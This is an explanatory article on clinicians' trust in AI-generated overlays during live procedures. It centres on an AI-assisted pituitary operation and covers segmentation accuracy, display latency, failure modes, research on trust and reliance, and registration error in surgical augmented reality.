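# Trust in AI-generated overlays shown to clinicians during procedures

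## What AI overlays are and what it means to trust them

An AI overlay is a mark, outline, colour or instruction that an artificial-intelligence model adds on or beside the live view of a medical procedure. Surgeons who operate through small openings, endoscopists and clinicians who use ultrasound already get most of their information about the inside of the patient from a screen. A model that processes the same video can outline a gland, draw a box around a suspected polyp or colour a nerve. The operator then sees both the tissue and the overlay, and has to decide how far to act on the overlay.

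In May 2026, surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London removed an 11 mm tumour from a man's pituitary, a hormone-producing gland behind the nasal cavity and directly beneath the optic nerves. The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* describes how an endoscope, a thin camera, goes in through the nose and an AI model analyses its images. The endoscope leads to the sella, the bony hollow that holds the gland and provides the safe way in to the tumour. The carotid arteries, which feed the brain, run up either side of the sella. *PitSurgRT*, which presented an earlier recognition model for this operation, lists blindness and death among the results of damaging structures near the tumour.

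*First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight patients at one hospital. The system ran in six of them. Shortly before opening the bone, the team could press a foot pedal to show an outline of the sella over the endoscope picture. From the fourth patient onward, the model could also outline the carotids. Khan and colleagues call the sella the "go-zone" and the carotid regions "no-go". In the first operation, the model drew part of its go-zone over a carotid, so opening the bone wherever the outline lay could have led straight to the artery. The surgeon still had the unmarked picture on the main screen, and no patient in the series had an AI-related complication.

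### Where the overlay appears

The London team put its overlay on a second monitor that was largely unused in normal practice, where it doesn't cover any of the working picture. But the surgeon has to look away from that picture to see the overlay, then find the same spot again by eye on the main monitor.

With an overlay on the main monitor, the operator doesn't have to look away at a second screen. Enkaoua, Ramalhinho and colleagues (2025), in *Augmented reality system for endoscopic pituitary surgery with automatic registration*, drew information from a preoperative scan directly onto the endoscope video, as an alternative to a pointer whose position surgeons have to read on a different kind of image. In keyhole surgery or colonoscopy, though, the video is the operator's only view of the tissue, and a solid patch of colour hides the tissue beneath it until someone switches it off. An outline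 hides much less. Khan and colleagues chose outlines over filled shapes even for their second screen, to limit demands on the surgeon's attention.

Ultrasound is a slightly unusual case because the operator can see the patient's skin, the probe and the upper part of a needle directly, but only the screen shows where the needle tip is relative to a nerve or vessel. Colour laid over the nerve on that screen also lies over the grey texture that a trained operator would otherwise use to recognise it.

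Surgeons using a surgical microscope or a robot console already work while looking into a viewer. A microscope can show graphics in the eyepiece, and a console can add them to the stereo image from the robot's camera. The surgeon can see little else in either viewer, so to avoid the overlay they have to turn it off or stop working and lift their head.

Headsets can cover more of the clinician's view than other displays. In *Extended Reality for Enhancing Surgery*, Zachmann, Haddawy and colleagues (2026) distinguish displays through which the wearer sees the patient directly from displays that show the patient through a camera, where surgeons see even their own hands on video. Both have trouble with depth. If the software lays a half-transparent organ over the scene, the organ can seem to float above the patient instead of lying inside, and the hands and tools have to stay opaque or the wearer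 loses track of what is in front of what. A headset can also show virtual screens beside the operating field and leave the field itself uncovered. Pitt Neurosurgery's *Surreality Lab Advances Mixed-Reality Surgery From the Lab to the OR* (2026) reports a pituitary operation in which surgeons wore Apple Vision Pro goggles and could manipulate live imaging without breaking sterility. Zachmann and colleagues still describe the use of such technology during surgery as in its infancy.

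### What produces the drawing

Two outlines that look the same on the screen can come from quite different processes, and they go wrong differently.

In the older process, software aligns a CT or MRI taken before the operation with the patient's actual position, a step called registration, and then draws structures from the scan where they should be. This is classic augmented reality, and it doesn't need AI to recognise anything in the live picture. When it fails, the structures typically have the right shape, but the whole drawing is a few millimetres off because the alignment was poor or the tissue has since moved. Clinicians in *From Prototype to Practice*, a 2026 study of augmented reality for cancer surgery, raised registration errors as a concern when they talked about trust.

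Live recognition works from the video. A neural network, trained on frames in which people have marked the anatomy, labels the structures it finds in each new frame. Some networks only put a box around a structure. Others perform segmentation, assigning every pixel to a structure or to the background, and the display traces the edge. The overlay doesn't need to be aligned with a scan, so it can follow tissue that moves or that the surgeon has already cut. The typical error is misidentification. A crisp outline can surround the wrong structure, as in the first London case, or disappear and reappear from one frame to the next, as the carotid outlines sometimes did.

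A third source is a language model, or a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text and produces text. *Speak, Segment, Track, Navigate* (2026) presents an interactive system for video-guided skull-base surgery. It draws on work that includes models that outline an instrument when someone names it, and an AI "co-pilot" for pituitary surgery. One surgeon interviewed for *From Prototype to Practice* wanted a system that would follow the stage of the operation and respond to it, as well as display anatomy. An instruction is harder to check than an outline. The surgeon can compare a line around the sella with the bone beneath it, but an instruction such as "extend the opening to the left" leaves out the anatomical judgement behind it.

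For outlines, the usual measure of accuracy is the Dice score, which compares the area the model marked, A, with the area an expert marked, B:

Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

The bars stand for the number of pixels in an area, and A∩B is the part that both areas share. Suppose the expert's sella covers 900 pixels. A cautious model marks 600 pixels, all inside the sella, and scores 2 × 600 / (600 + 900) = 0.8. A looser model marks 1,350 pixels, the entire sella plus 450 pixels outside it, and scores 2 × 900 / (1,350 + 900), which is also 0.8. The difference matters to a surgeon about to open bone, because the first model leaves a third of the safe area unmarked and the second model's marking may cover an artery. Precision and recall show this difference. Precision is the share of the marked area that is correct, which is 100% for the cautious model and 67% for the looser one. Recall is the share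 of the true area that the model marked, which is 67% for the cautious model and 100% for the looser one. Khan and colleagues report all three measures.

### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

Researchers developed the vocabulary for trust in automation by studying autopilots, ships and factories. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is exposed to harm. Reliance is what the person then does. With an overlay, that means cutting inside the line, moving a planned incision towards it, or ignoring it. In their account, beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it. Workload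 and people's confidence in their own skill also affect what they do, whatever they think of the machine.

Trust calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Overtrust can lead to misuse. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in after a navigation fault. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) give medical examples in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine with faulty software, relied on it too heavily and patients were severely harmed, while clinicians who face constant, unspecific drug-safety alerts learn to override them. Wong and colleagues plot actual against perceived trustworthiness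 and treat the diagonal as good calibration. The plot is useful, but its vertical axis combines what users believe with how far they rely on the system, which Lee and See carefully distinguished.

Specificity, Lee and See's term for whether a person trusts the parts of a system separately, matters a good deal for overlays. Before its first use in patients, the London model was far better at outlining the sella than the carotids, so a well-calibrated surgeon would have trusted the sella outline and doubted the carotid one. The trust questionnaire in that study produced a single median for the team of four, 4.3 out of 7, so readers cannot tell whether anyone trusted the two outlines differently.

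Clinicians can rely on AI too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, including one's own correct judgement. Under-reliance is keeping one's own answer when the machine's is better. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 experiment with dermatologists, found that under-reliance was common. Dermatologists whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer about 10% of the time.

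The evidence suggests that a questionnaire can't predict which of these errors a clinician will make. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. The radiologists rated the "AI" advice as poorer, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses, and wrong advice misled them under either label. About 28% of the radiologists got both of the wrongly advised cases wrong, and about the same share got both right. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in ratings may have been too small to matter, or that the radiologists may have given the answer they thought respectable.

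Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found a similar split between trust and behaviour within individual recommendations. Their 68 participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). This happened even though the trust score included a question about how likely they were to act on the advice, which should have brought trust and behaviour closer together. The study was a pilot with short written cases and advice that was wrong more often than right, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to any real clinic. But clinicians in practice can also trust a suggestion less and still follow it. A surgeon, for example, might give an outline 3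 out of 7 and still open the bone inside it because blood has hidden the other landmarks.

Correlations show a similar pattern. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* tested a purpose-built questionnaire on 146 people whose first decision had differed from the AI's advice. The correlation between trust scores and moving towards the advice was 0.35, which accounts for about an eighth of the variation in behaviour. For an older general-purpose survey, the correlation was 0.24.

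Most healthcare research has measured trust by questionnaire. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that only 57 measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour and 6 checked whether trust matched the AI's correctness, with some studies using more than one method. Strong and colleagues warn that a rise in reported trust does not necessarily mean that reliance is well calibrated. Of the 140 studies, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation, which mostly means looking at a recording or a stored image.

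### Why a live procedure is different

A radiologist who doubts an AI's mark on a stored X-ray can enlarge the image, compare it with an older one, ask a colleague, and correct the report the next morning. A clinician in the middle of an operation has seconds and usually has both hands busy, so even switching the overlay off takes a pedal, a voice command or an assistant. The view also keeps changing. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, which showed surgeons a single still image, lists rapid shifts of viewpoint and heavier mental load among the things its method left out. At the 24 frames per second of the London system, one minute of overlay contains 1,440 separate drawings, too many to inspect one by one. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that complacency, meaning reduced monitoring of an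 automated system, arises when manual tasks compete with that system for the operator's attention, as they normally do in surgery. Clinicians say they trust AI less when the stakes are higher. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 people in acute care, 75% expressed trust in AI for stable ward patients and 44% for the critically ill. These figures measure stated trust, which may differ from how clinicians act, and in surgery the consequences of that mismatch can be permanent, as with a cut into the carotid.

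## How an AI overlay is produced and how it goes wrong

The pituitary system that surgeons used in London comes from University College London (UCL). Khan and colleagues describe its hardware, training and errors in enough detail to trace a single frame from the endoscope to the second monitor and see where an outline can go wrong.

### From the camera to the outline

The endoscope video arrives at 24 frames a second, and each frame is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. A capture card copies the frames from the main monitor's feed into the memory of a graphics processor in the operating theatre. The system needs no network connection. Because it works on a copy of the video, a crash should not affect the surgeon's main picture.

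The frame then goes through a vision transformer, a neural network that splits an image into patches and uses "attention" blocks to relate them to one another (Hudson, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in pituitary surgery*). A patch of featureless bone can therefore get its label partly from what lies around it. The UCL network derives from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, so it started out with visual features learned from other pictures. This approach, called transfer learning, reduces the number of surgical images that developers need.

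Networks that produce overlays need some hand-drawn outlines to learn from. For one network, two neurosurgical residents outlined the sella, carotid arteries, optic nerves and clival recess (a hollow in the bone near the sella) in 2,157 frames from 110 patients, and a senior surgeon checked a sample. Training adjusts the network until its output resembles those drawings. The network has no other information about where an artery runs, so any habit the two residents shared is likely to appear in the overlay.

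For each new frame, the network produces a set of probabilities for every pixel, one for each structure and one for background. Software needs a rule to turn these into a shape. *ConsisTNet* (Mao, Das and colleagues, 2025), an earlier UCL model for the same operation, gives each pixel the label with the highest probability. Another common rule is a threshold, which labels a pixel only if its probability passes a fixed value. If a pixel has a probability of 0.45 for sella, 0.40 for carotid and 0.15 for background, the first rule labels it sella, while a threshold of 0.5 leaves it blank. Either way, the overlay doesn't show the surgeon that carotid was almost as probable as sella. Lowering the threshold enlarges the marked area, which raises recall and usually lowers precision.

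Finally, the software traces the edge of the labelled area, draws the line over the frame and sends the result to the monitor. The line is equally crisp whether the probability drops from 0.99 to 0.01 at that edge or from 0.51 to 0.49. It can also look more precise than the calculation behind it. ConsisTNet, for example, assigns one label to each 4-by-4 block of pixels, and the software then enlarges the result. The newer UCL system can display a confidence score beside the outline, but it calculates that score from the same probabilities.

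### What the accuracy figures mean for the operator

Khan and colleagues trained the network on data from 97 of the 110 patients and tested it on the other 13. Splitting by patient matters because frames from one operation look very similar, so a network trained on some of them would do well on the rest.

| Structure | Precision | Recall | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sella | 84.7% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
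| Carotid arteries | 54.3% | 13.6% | 21.8% |

For every 1,000 pixels of sella, the network marked 880, plus about 159 pixels that weren't sella. These figures don't show where the extra pixels were. They might not matter much if they were spread thinly around the rim, but they could be disastrous if they formed a single patch over an artery.

For every 1,000 pixels of carotid, the network marked 136 and missed 864. It also marked about 114 pixels that weren't carotid. Tissue outside a "no-go" outline is safer than tissue inside it, but only because the marked tissue is so likely to be artery. A surgeon who sees no outline learns almost nothing about whether it is safe to cut there. In a region of 10,000 pixels that includes 1,000 pixels of carotid, a pixel picked at random has a 10% chance of being artery. The network would mark 250 pixels and leave 9,750 blank. Since 864 of the blank pixels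 are artery, a blank pixel still has an 8.9% chance of being artery.

Marking too much sella may lead the surgeon to open bone over something else, while marking too much carotid mostly makes the surgeon more cautious. The dangerous error for the carotid is a miss, and misses were by far the network's most common error. Before first use, the team considered a Dice score of about 70% a reasonable minimum for the sella but set no minimum for the carotids.

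These percentages come from an earlier version of the system than the ones surgeons used. After the test, the team retrained the same design on all 110 patients, and added each trial patient to the training data before the next deployment. The extra data probably helped, but Khan and colleagues give no new percentages for the versions used in theatre. They describe each case briefly, such as "only partially correct" for a man who had already had two pituitary operations. An average over 13 patients can easily hide a poor result for someone with anatomy as unusual as his.

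### Delay

Khan and colleagues found that the software took 50 to 100 milliseconds to draw an outline after receiving a frame. A new frame arrives every 42 milliseconds, so one or two more have arrived by the time the outline is ready. The camera and monitor add delays that this measurement does not include.

An overlay can lag even when the neural network behind it is fast. ConsisTNet reached 202 frames a second on the same model of graphics processor, or about 5 milliseconds per frame, but a system also has to capture, convert and display each picture, and those steps can take longer than the recognition itself.

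What the delay does on screen depends on how fast the view is moving. Suppose the surgeon shifts the endoscope and the tissue appears to slide across the picture at 20 mm a second:

20 mm/s × 0.1 s = 2 mm

If the software draws the outline on the newest frame, the line trails the bone by 2 mm. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, it trails by 1 mm. If the software draws the outline on the frame it analysed, the line fits the bone, but the whole picture is 2 mm behind the live view. That is tolerable on a second monitor, but on the main monitor the surgeon would be operating from delayed video. Surgeons in one of the London operations noticed a lag between the two screens after the computer had been running for two procedures.

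The error caused by delay disappears when the camera stops. Mao and colleagues describe the endoscope as largely stationary during the stage before the surgeon opens the bone, when the UCL team intended the overlay to help. Delay would be a greater problem in a procedure where the camera keeps moving, such as colonoscopy.

### How each failure looks on screen

An operator usually can't see the cause of an error, only its effect on the picture. The judgements in the right-hand column are inferences from how each failure looks, not detection rates from experiments.

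| Failure | Appearance | Can the operator notice it unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No outline, or an outline around only part of the structure | Only by already knowing that the structure should be there |
| Flickering | The outline vanishes, returns or changes shape while the view is still | Yes |
| Displaced | The shape is about right but sits to one side | Yes if it trails a moving camera and catches up; a constant offset shows only against a visible landmark |
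| Distorted by an instrument | The edge bends or breaks where a tool crosses it | Usually, because the distortion moves with the tool |
| Stable and wrong | A steady, plausible outline around the wrong tissue | Only by recognising the anatomy independently |

Flicker arises because many networks process each frame separately. If glare or a little blood moves a pixel's sella probability from 0.51 to 0.49, its label can change even though the anatomy hasn't. ConsisTNet was designed to fix this by using information from preceding frames and by penalizing outputs that change between consecutive frames during training. To measure steadiness, Mao and colleagues used a separate tracking program to carry each predicted outline forward to the next frame, then compared it with the outline the network produced there.

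Successive outlines of the sella agreed more closely than those from the group's earlier single-frame model. Their intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, rose from 82.85% to 86.63%. Agreement with the surgeons' drawings hardly changed, from 66.59% to 66.84%. For the clival recess, the outlines became steadier and very slightly less accurate.

The same comparison included networks that place points on landmarks. Two of them produced points that moved only about 4 pixels from one frame to the next but were nearly 90 pixels from where the surgeons had placed them. ConsisTNet's points moved 7 pixels and were 55 pixels away. Steadiness is still useful because a flickering line is distracting and hard to use. But operators who have learned to distrust a flickering outline lose that warning once developers smooth it, and the outline may still be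 wrong.

Distortion by instruments is easier to spot. A tool that crosses the sella hides some of the bone that the network needs, and the outline deforms around the tool. The surgeon can withdraw the tool and look again, but it is there because the surgeon is working in that area, so the outline is least reliable at the moment of cutting. The London team criticised the overlay for this distortion as well as for its carotid outlines.

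A stable outline in the wrong place is the most worrying failure in the table because the line itself doesn't look wrong. Pituitary surgeons have independent checks. The London surgeons used the overlay at the stage when they would normally also use image guidance and a Doppler probe, which detects blood vessels without relying on the endoscope picture. Surgeons can also look at the tissue without the overlay. In *Mixed Reality Guidance of a Surgical Scalpel Using Magic Leap* (2025), a headset study on a 3D-printed liver, some surgeons briefly switched the guidance off to check the bare model.

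A clinician can check an overlay by switching it off and looking at the tissue, but only if the structure is visible. *AENEAS Project* (Staartjes, Sarwin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that recognises visible structures in pituitary surgery and extrapolates from them to structures the surgeon has not yet reached. This could be much more useful than outlining something already in view, but it is much harder to verify because switching off the overlay reveals only the tissue in front of the hidden structure.

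### How far experts agree on the right answer

All of these accuracy figures compare a network's output with an outline that a person drew. Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, measured how closely such outlines agree. The sella appears as a bulge in the bone, and they defined its boundary as where the bulge flattens out or a neighbouring structure begins, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. On 20 randomly chosen images, each from a different operation, the Dice score was 76.4% between trainees, 80.2% between trainees and consultants, and 85.2% between consultants.

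If two people outlined the sella as identical circles 12 mm across, a Dice score of 85.2% would mean that the circles' centers were about 1.4 mm apart, and a score of 76.4% would mean about 2.2 mm. This is only a rough guide, because real outlines also differ in shape and size, but it suggests that the disagreement between trainees is about as large as the 2 mm delay error above.

The 2024 team addressed the problem by consensus. Trainees outlined each image in duplicate and settled their differences by discussion, then two consultants who had performed the operations adjusted the outlines with the full video available. This makes the labels more dependable, but the boundary remains uncertain where the bone has no sharp edge.

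The newer network's 86.4% against the consultants' 85.2% doesn't show that the network outlines the sella better than a consultant. The images were different, and the same two residents labelled both the network's training frames and its test frames, so it scored well partly by reproducing their style. At this level, a higher Dice score may reflect closer imitation of particular annotators rather than a more accurate outline of the anatomy.

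The disagreement is also concentrated at the edge of the outline. When six experts outlined the sella on six images without AI, all 36 drawings included its centre, yet their average Dice score against the consensus was only 73.4%. This disagreement matters when a surgeon is deciding how far to extend the opening towards an artery, but not when they only want to confirm where the middle of the sella lies.

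The reference labels for the carotids are less complete. The surgeons who labelled the ConsisTNet images marked the sella and clival recess in every frame but the other structures in at most 65% of frames, because the bone often has no visible feature to mark. Missing labels leave a network with fewer examples to learn from and testers with fewer places where they can say with confidence that it is wrong.

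### When the overlay is a sentence

A vision-language model generates text piece by piece based on probability, and the text has no outline that the operator could compare with the anatomy. Hudson and colleagues describe PitVQA-Net, which answers questions about the stage of a pituitary operation, and SurgicalVLM-Agent, which adds information about earlier events and works as a chatbot during surgery.

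An instruction such as "extend the opening to the left" can be wrong because the model identified the wrong structure, gave the wrong direction or left out a step that should come first. It may also have been correct for the frame it came from but out of date by the time the surgeon has read it, since a three-second delay is 72 frames at 24 frames per second. The wording is equally fluent in each case. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (2026) warns that generated answers can appear authoritative while being incomplete or incorrect.

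A correct answer can also come from the wrong evidence. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SurgCheck*, built a test for this from 1,933 frames of gallbladder operations. An ordinary question might be "What action is the bipolar performing?" The bipolar is an instrument that seals tissue with electric current, so its name alone suggests the answer. The paired question kept the same image and correct answer but replaced the name with a red box, an arrow, the instrument's position or a description such as the tool in the surgeon's right hand.

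All five models that the researchers trained on the ordinary questions scored 3.7 to 8 percentage points lower on the paired ones. PitVQA-Net, retrained for this test, fell from 74.05% to 66.81%. Some of the drop may come from unfamiliar wording, since training had used only the ordinary form. Models without this training lost at most 3.4 points and one improved slightly, although none reached 30% on either form. Removing the image altogether gave stronger evidence. Performance barely dropped on questions about what an instrument was doing and to which tissue, so the models had been answering largely from the words. A model like that would be right whenever a surgeon used an instrument in the usual way, but would tend to give the same answer when something unusual was happening.

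Scoring the text is also a problem, because a measure that counts matching words would rate "the artery is left of the instrument" and "the artery is right of the instrument" as nearly identical. *An Approach to Enriching Surgical Video Datasets for Fine-Grained Spatial-Temporal Understanding* (2026) addresses this by extracting any boxes and times from a model's answer and comparing them with the correct ones. This works only if the answer contains a location or a time.

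Developers could have the model draw a box around what it is describing, which would give the operator something to check. At present, a model that names an object correctly may not locate it correctly. In *Evaluating Large Vision–language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026), Qwen2.5, a vision-language model, was better than a dedicated detection model at recognising instruments but worse at locating them. *Can DeepSeek Reason Like a Surgeon?* (2025) had earlier found that a general-purpose model interpreted surgical actions poorly and could not locate objects accurately. Newer models may well do better, but developers would still need to test the accuracy of the boxes separately from that of the descriptions.

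Step-by-step guidance must also predict what should happen next. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trauma THOMPSON*, filmed five emergency procedures from the clinician's viewpoint, some with standard equipment and some with improvised tools such as a belt used as a tourniquet. The best model trained on standard procedures named the current action correctly in 65.59% of standard clips but only 14.49% of improvised ones. Predicting the next action was harder, and the best models were correct in only about 8% of improvised clips. Adding improvised examples to the training data improved the results considerably, so the poor performance is partly due to missing data. But guidance systems will still encounter situations that their training data didn't include, probably most often in emergencies.

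In several recent AR systems, the language model selects what to display and does not write the medical guidance. *LLMs Enable Context-Aware Augmented Reality in Surgical Navigation* (Javaheri, Ghamarnejad and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to interpret surgeons' spoken requests to an AR system in simulated tasks and during pancreatic operations. Users completed tasks faster with it than with conventional speech commands. *Speak, Segment, Track, Navigate* also turns speech into tasks such as outlining anatomy or tracking an instrument in live video. If the model misunderstands a request, the surgeon gets the wrong display and can usually see that straight away. Any outline the model calls up can still fail in the ways listed in the table.

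Systems that generate the guidance itself have appeared mainly in teaching and emergency care. *Research on the application of LLaVA model based on QLoRA fine-tuning* (2026) describes one that adds generated explanations to AR for medical students, and *eXplainMR* (2025) does something similar for people learning ultrasound. *A Smart-Glasses for Emergency Medical Services via Multimodal Multitask Learning* (2025) presents EMSGlass, a system for ambulance crews that combines the view of the scene with text and vital signs. According to the paper, earlier smart-glasses assistants lacked either that combination or thorough user studies in real conditions. A 2026 survey, *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence*, still lists validation among the obstacles to using such glasses in healthcare.

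The most impressive accuracy claim comes from ICT&Health's *Surgeons learn independently with AI and XR technology* (2025), which describes a system that used a first-person camera to monitor trainees as they practised removing a tumour from a polymer kidney made for the exercise, and gave them corrective instructions. Its principal investigator said it was 99.9% accurate in guiding one crucial step. Because this figure is the investigator's own and covers a single step on a model, it is weak evidence of how the system would perform on a bleeding patient with anatomy new to it.

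## Which augmented-reality design rules carry over to AI overlays

Surgeons used computer-graphics overlays long before neural networks could outline structures such as the sella. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Overlain Display a Right Choice for AR Navigation?*, trace the idea to a head-mounted display from 1968 and a 1980s system that showed CT images in an operating microscope. Designers have since arrived at some working rules: preferring outlines to filled shapes, keeping graphics behind the instruments, adding depth cues, showing the margin of error, and checking the drawing against a landmark whose position is certain. Some of these rules follow from how people see and should hold however the drawing is produced. Others work only because the drawing comes from a scan of the same patient, which live recognition does not use.

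### What goes wrong when graphics lie on tissue

Most keyhole surgeons work from a flat monitor, where neither the anatomy nor the overlay has any depth, as *The Effect of Luminance on Depth Perception in Augmented Reality* points out. Viewers infer depth from cues such as occlusion, where a near object hides part of a far one. If software draws a vessel on top of the video, the vessel hides part of the liver's surface and appears to lie in front of it, even if it is 2 cm inside the liver. Making the vessel half transparent doesn't make it appear behind the surface. A surgeon could then misjudge how much tissue to cut before reaching the vessel. *Toward augmented reality in laparoscopic liver surgery using electromagnetic tracking*, a 2026 feasibility study in patients, describes the problem as worst for vessels and tumours deep in the liver.

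Graphics also hide the tissue they lie on. Ramalhinho, Bulathsinhala and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing augmented reality displays in laparoscopic liver surgery*, tried three displays during 13 keyhole liver procedures in London. For each patient, an engineer aligned a 3D model from the CT scan with the video. The surgeon then moved the camera and answered questions about the overlay, but did not use it to guide the operation. One display showed the vessels inside a transparent liver surface, but the first three surgeons to see it thought the surface hid too much of the video. Another confined the vessels to a circle in the middle of the video, as if the surgeon were looking through a hole in the liver. All four surgeons who saw this version rated their confidence in locating structures at 4 out of 5, compared with medians of 3.5 and 3 for the other displays.

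The comparison is weak because mostly different surgeons saw each display, and one display had only three ratings. The preferred version also hid the most tissue within its circle, because it showed the vessels there on a black background without video. That may be fine on a separate screen while nobody is cutting, which is how the surgeons saw it. On the main monitor, it would remove the live view of the area where the surgeon had pointed the camera.

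An overlay can also cover the tip of an instrument, which hides the tip from the surgeon and removes a cue to depth. According to the 2026 liver study, overlays drawn across instruments may limit the use of AR while surgeons are removing tissue.

Headsets add a focusing problem. When someone looks at a near object, their eyes turn inward and focus at the object's distance. Microsoft's HoloLens can show a graphic at arm's length, so the eyes turn inward, but its optics force them to focus at 2 m. *Registration Techniques for Clinical Applications of Three-Dimensional Augmented Reality Devices* explains that the wearer cannot focus on the graphic and a nearby patient at once and has to switch between them. It cites an experiment in which people joined dots with a ruler. Their errors averaged 2.2 mm (maximum 5.8 mm) when a headset displayed the dots and 0.9 mm (maximum 2.7 mm) when the dots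 were on paper.

The focal conflict may not explain the whole difference, since a headset can also show a dot in slightly the wrong place. Wang, Southwick and colleagues (2024), in *The geometry of the vergence-accommodation conflict in mixed reality systems*, call the conflict one potential source of errors in judging distance in such displays. The conflict depends on the optics, so an AI overlay in the same headset would have the same problem. A monitor avoids it because the graphic and the video are on the same surface.

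### Registration error

To align a scan with a patient, software needs points it can find in both. These are often markers, called fiducials, placed on the skin or fixed to bone. Engineers distinguish three errors. Fiducial localisation error (FLE) is the distance between a marker's measured and true positions. Fiducial registration error (FRE) is the distance left between matching markers after the software has found the best alignment. Target registration error (TRE) is the misalignment at the place where the surgeon will work. *Registration Metrics*, a university course text, stresses that researchers have to measure TRE at points the alignment did not use.

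Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, derived the standard approximation, which *Fiducial detection and registration for 3D IMRT QA with organ‐specific dose information* also applies to radiotherapy checks:

TRE² ≈ (FLE² / N) × [1 + ⅓ (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

N is the number of markers, and both errors are root-mean-square values. The subscripts refer to three perpendicular axes through the centre of the group of markers. For each axis, d is the target's distance from it and f is the markers' root-mean-square distance. The error at the target therefore shrinks as the number of markers rises and grows as the target moves away from the centre of the group, though it grows more slowly when the markers are more widely spread.

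Suppose a team arranges four markers evenly so that f is 50 mm for every axis, and locates each marker with an error of 2 mm. The target is 100 mm from the centre. The three values of d² then add up to 2 × 100², or 20,000 mm², whichever direction the target lies in:

TRE² ≈ (4 / 4) × [1 + ⅓ (20,000 / 2,500)] = 3.67 mm²

The target error is the square root of this, about 1.9 mm. A related formula, FRE² = (1 − 2/N) × FLE², gives the error that remains at the markers. The table applies both formulas to four and eight markers with the same spread.

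| Markers | Target's distance from centre | Error at markers (FRE) | Error at target (TRE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 mm | 1.4 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 4 | 100 mm | 1.4 mm | 1.9 mm |
| 8 | 0 mm | 1.7 mm | 0.7 mm |
| 8 | 100 mm | 1.7 mm | 1.4 mm |

Doubling the number of markers makes the fit at the markers, measured by fiducial registration error (FRE), look worse but improves the alignment at the target. *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck* states that FRE is the only accuracy figure the team can obtain during registration and warns that it may mislead the surgeon. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that accuracy is generally worst near the markers that fit best. A marker far from the rest strongly influences the alignment, so the software fits the model closely to that marker's measured position, even if the measurement is wrong. A close fit there is therefore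 poor evidence of accuracy.

The simple formula assumes that localisation errors are similar for every marker and in every direction. *General Approach to First-Order Error Prediction in Rigid Point Registration* (Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick, 2010) extended the method to cases where they differ. Both versions treat the patient as a rigid object, which is reasonable for a skull but not for a liver. Ramalhinho and colleagues found that the gas used to inflate the abdomen bends the liver out of the shape it had in the scan, and that the overlay could look particularly inaccurate from some angles.

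If the tissue at the target has moved 5 mm, and the registration error is equally likely to point in any direction, the squared errors add:

√(3.67 + 25) ≈ 5.4 mm

Using eight markers instead of four reduces the error only to about 5.2 mm. Better registration can't do much once the organ has changed shape, so the surgical team has to scan it again or estimate how it has deformed.

In favourable conditions, registration can be very accurate. *Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality in Mesial Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* reports a mean initial target error of 0.74 mm in brain operations where a CT scan in the operating theatre aligned the system automatically. For pituitary surgery, *The Role of Virtual and Augmented Reality in Transsphenoidal Surgical Approaches* cites a mean error of 2.23 mm in five patients. However, *Augmented Reality in Navigated Surgery*, a 2026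 review of 61 clinical studies, found that measures of accuracy varied substantially and rated the quality of the evidence as generally low or very low.

### The wearer's eyes

A headset that shows a scan or a planned needle path beside the operating field needs the positions of the patient and instruments. To draw the same path on the patient, a transparent headset also needs the position of the wearer's eyes relative to the display. Wearers can calibrate the headset by lining up virtual points with real ones. Ye and colleagues argue that this makes accuracy depend on the user, because people's eyes differ, and that the calibration can become wrong during an operation if the headset slips or the eyes refocus.

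A review covered 60 papers on head-mounted navigation. Many of the papers tested it on artificial models, and most placed the graphics directly over the target. Across the 25 papers that compared a planned path with the actual one, the mean error was 3.02 mm. A conventional navigation system from Medtronic had an error of 1.45 mm. In one orthopaedic study, accuracy differed significantly between users, and the mean errors were 8.22 mm on a test object and 10.89 mm on a model of a patient.

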